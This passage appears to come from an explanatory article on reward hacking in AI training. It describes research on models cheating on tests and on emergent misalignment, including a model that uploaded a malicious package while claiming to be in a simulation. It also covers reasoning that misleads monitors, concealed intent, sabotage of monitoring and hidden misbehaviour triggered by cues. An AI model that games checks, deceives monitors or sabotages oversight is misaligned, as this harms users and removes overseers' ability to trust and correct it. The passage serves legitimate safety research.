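*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) used the same method with text games such as Wordle. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced but did not eliminate them. Pressuring a model by telling it that it would be replaced if it lost had little effect. In a series of games, models that had hacked once almost always hacked again.

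### Monitoring

A monitor can catch cheating that instructions fail to prevent, but a model's written reasoning can mislead the monitor. In the most serious of the four Anthropic incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic later tested a monitor that reads such reasoning, the monitor missed this incident because it accepted the model's claim. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. Researchers have also found that training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can lead the model to conceal its intent.

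### From cheating to sabotage

Cheating in training can affect a model's behaviour beyond the tasks where it happens. *Emergent misalignment* occurs when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads a model to behave badly in unrelated situations. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether cheating has this effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025).

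Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe the experiment, which they reproduced with open models at the UK's AI Security Institute:

1. The researchers give a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in its prompt or in synthetic documents that it trains on.
2. They train it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks where those cheats work. One cheat is to end the program early with a signal that reports success.
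3. Once the model has learned to cheat, they test it in unrelated situations, including some where it can disrupt a monitoring system or frame a colleague.

In Anthropic's experiment, the models that learned to cheat also behaved badly in the unrelated tests. Training on the documents alone didn't have this effect, which suggests the cheating caused it. MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that models learn from their original training text to associate cheating with other kinds of bad behaviour, so reinforcing one also strengthens the rest.

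*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary safety training removed only part of the problem. The models then behaved well in tests that resembled conversations, but up to 70% of the earlier misbehaviour remained on some tests where they acted as agents.

The results with open models were less consistent. Golechha and colleagues trained models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families, and most learned to cheat. One small Olmo model then misbehaved in 65% of runs of the test about framing a colleague, but in only 2.5% to 5.5% of runs of the three other tests they report. For two models, the documents alone increased misbehaviour, so cheating doesn't explain all of it. Some models tried to solve the problem honestly in their written reasoning and then submitted a cheat, which a monitor of that reasoning could easily miss.

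### Giving a model permission to cheat

*Inoculation prompting* is a way to stop a model that learns to cheat from also learning other bad behaviour. During training, developers add a line to the prompt that says cheating is acceptable on this task. The model may still cheat and earn reward, but because it has permission, training is less likely to strengthen a general tendency to break rules. The developers remove the line when they test or release the model.

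MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. For example, a model that misbehaved in 20% of tests without inoculation would misbehave in 2% to 5% with it. Anthropic has started using the method in training its Claude models.

Inoculation doesn't make the grader more accurate, and it doesn't necessarily prevent cheating during training. When Golechha and colleagues trained a small Olmo model with six different prompts, it learned to cheat with all of them, and fastest when asked to. They didn't clearly reproduce inoculation's benefit, and on two of the tests, misbehaviour was highest with inoculation prompts. This is weak evidence against the method, because they ran each prompt only once and used settings that seemed to produce less misalignment in general.

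The method can also be used when a model is trained on examples instead of through reinforcement learning. Anthropic describes a model trained on examples of cheating on tests, with prompts that asked for the cheating. The model did not learn to cheat without being asked.

### Bad behaviour that returns with a cue

Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation can hide bad behaviour instead of removing it. They trained GPT-4.1 on examples of insecure code, with a prompt that described it as a malicious, evil assistant. Afterwards it behaved well in ordinary tests but gave harmful or extreme answers when the prompt described it as "a maximally truth-seeking AI". That prompt had no such effect on the original model.

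They call this *conditional misalignment*, because the behaviour appears only with certain cues, which can be hard to predict. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, with a prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. The model almost never claimed to be Hitler without that prompt, but did so nearly every time with it, compared with 31% for a model trained without inoculation. Even a prompt telling it never to adopt unexpected characters sometimes brought the persona back.

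Diluting bad examples with good ones had a similar weakness. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation gave bad answers less than 0.4% of the time in standard tests, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for answers in the form of computer code. This matters for cheating because developers also train on mixtures of tasks, only some of which may have loopholes.

These experiments trained models on fixed examples, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues therefore tested two features of that setting. They trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, then added the inoculation prompt to unrelated questions as a cue. The model misbehaved 11.6% of the time when trained on its own answers and 21.6% when trained on another model's. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, training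 on answers that included written reasoning reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%.

So inoculation probably works better in Anthropic's setting than in most of these experiments, but neither feature removed the problem completely. MacDiarmid and colleagues' own results support this. When they inserted permission to cheat into finished attempts and trained a model on these examples, inoculation did not prevent the misbehaviour.

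Dubiński and colleagues did not test full reinforcement learning, and they suspect that cheating on tests is easier to inoculate against than behaviour with more sinister associations. Developers who use the method can check for the remaining problem by testing models with prompts that resemble the inoculation line, including ones that say the opposite. This check is important for coding agents because a user might innocently write that shortcuts are fine.

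A related method, *recontextualization*, collects a model's responses to prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trains the model as if it had given them to prompts that allow misbehaviour. The model learns to behave well even when it has permission not to.
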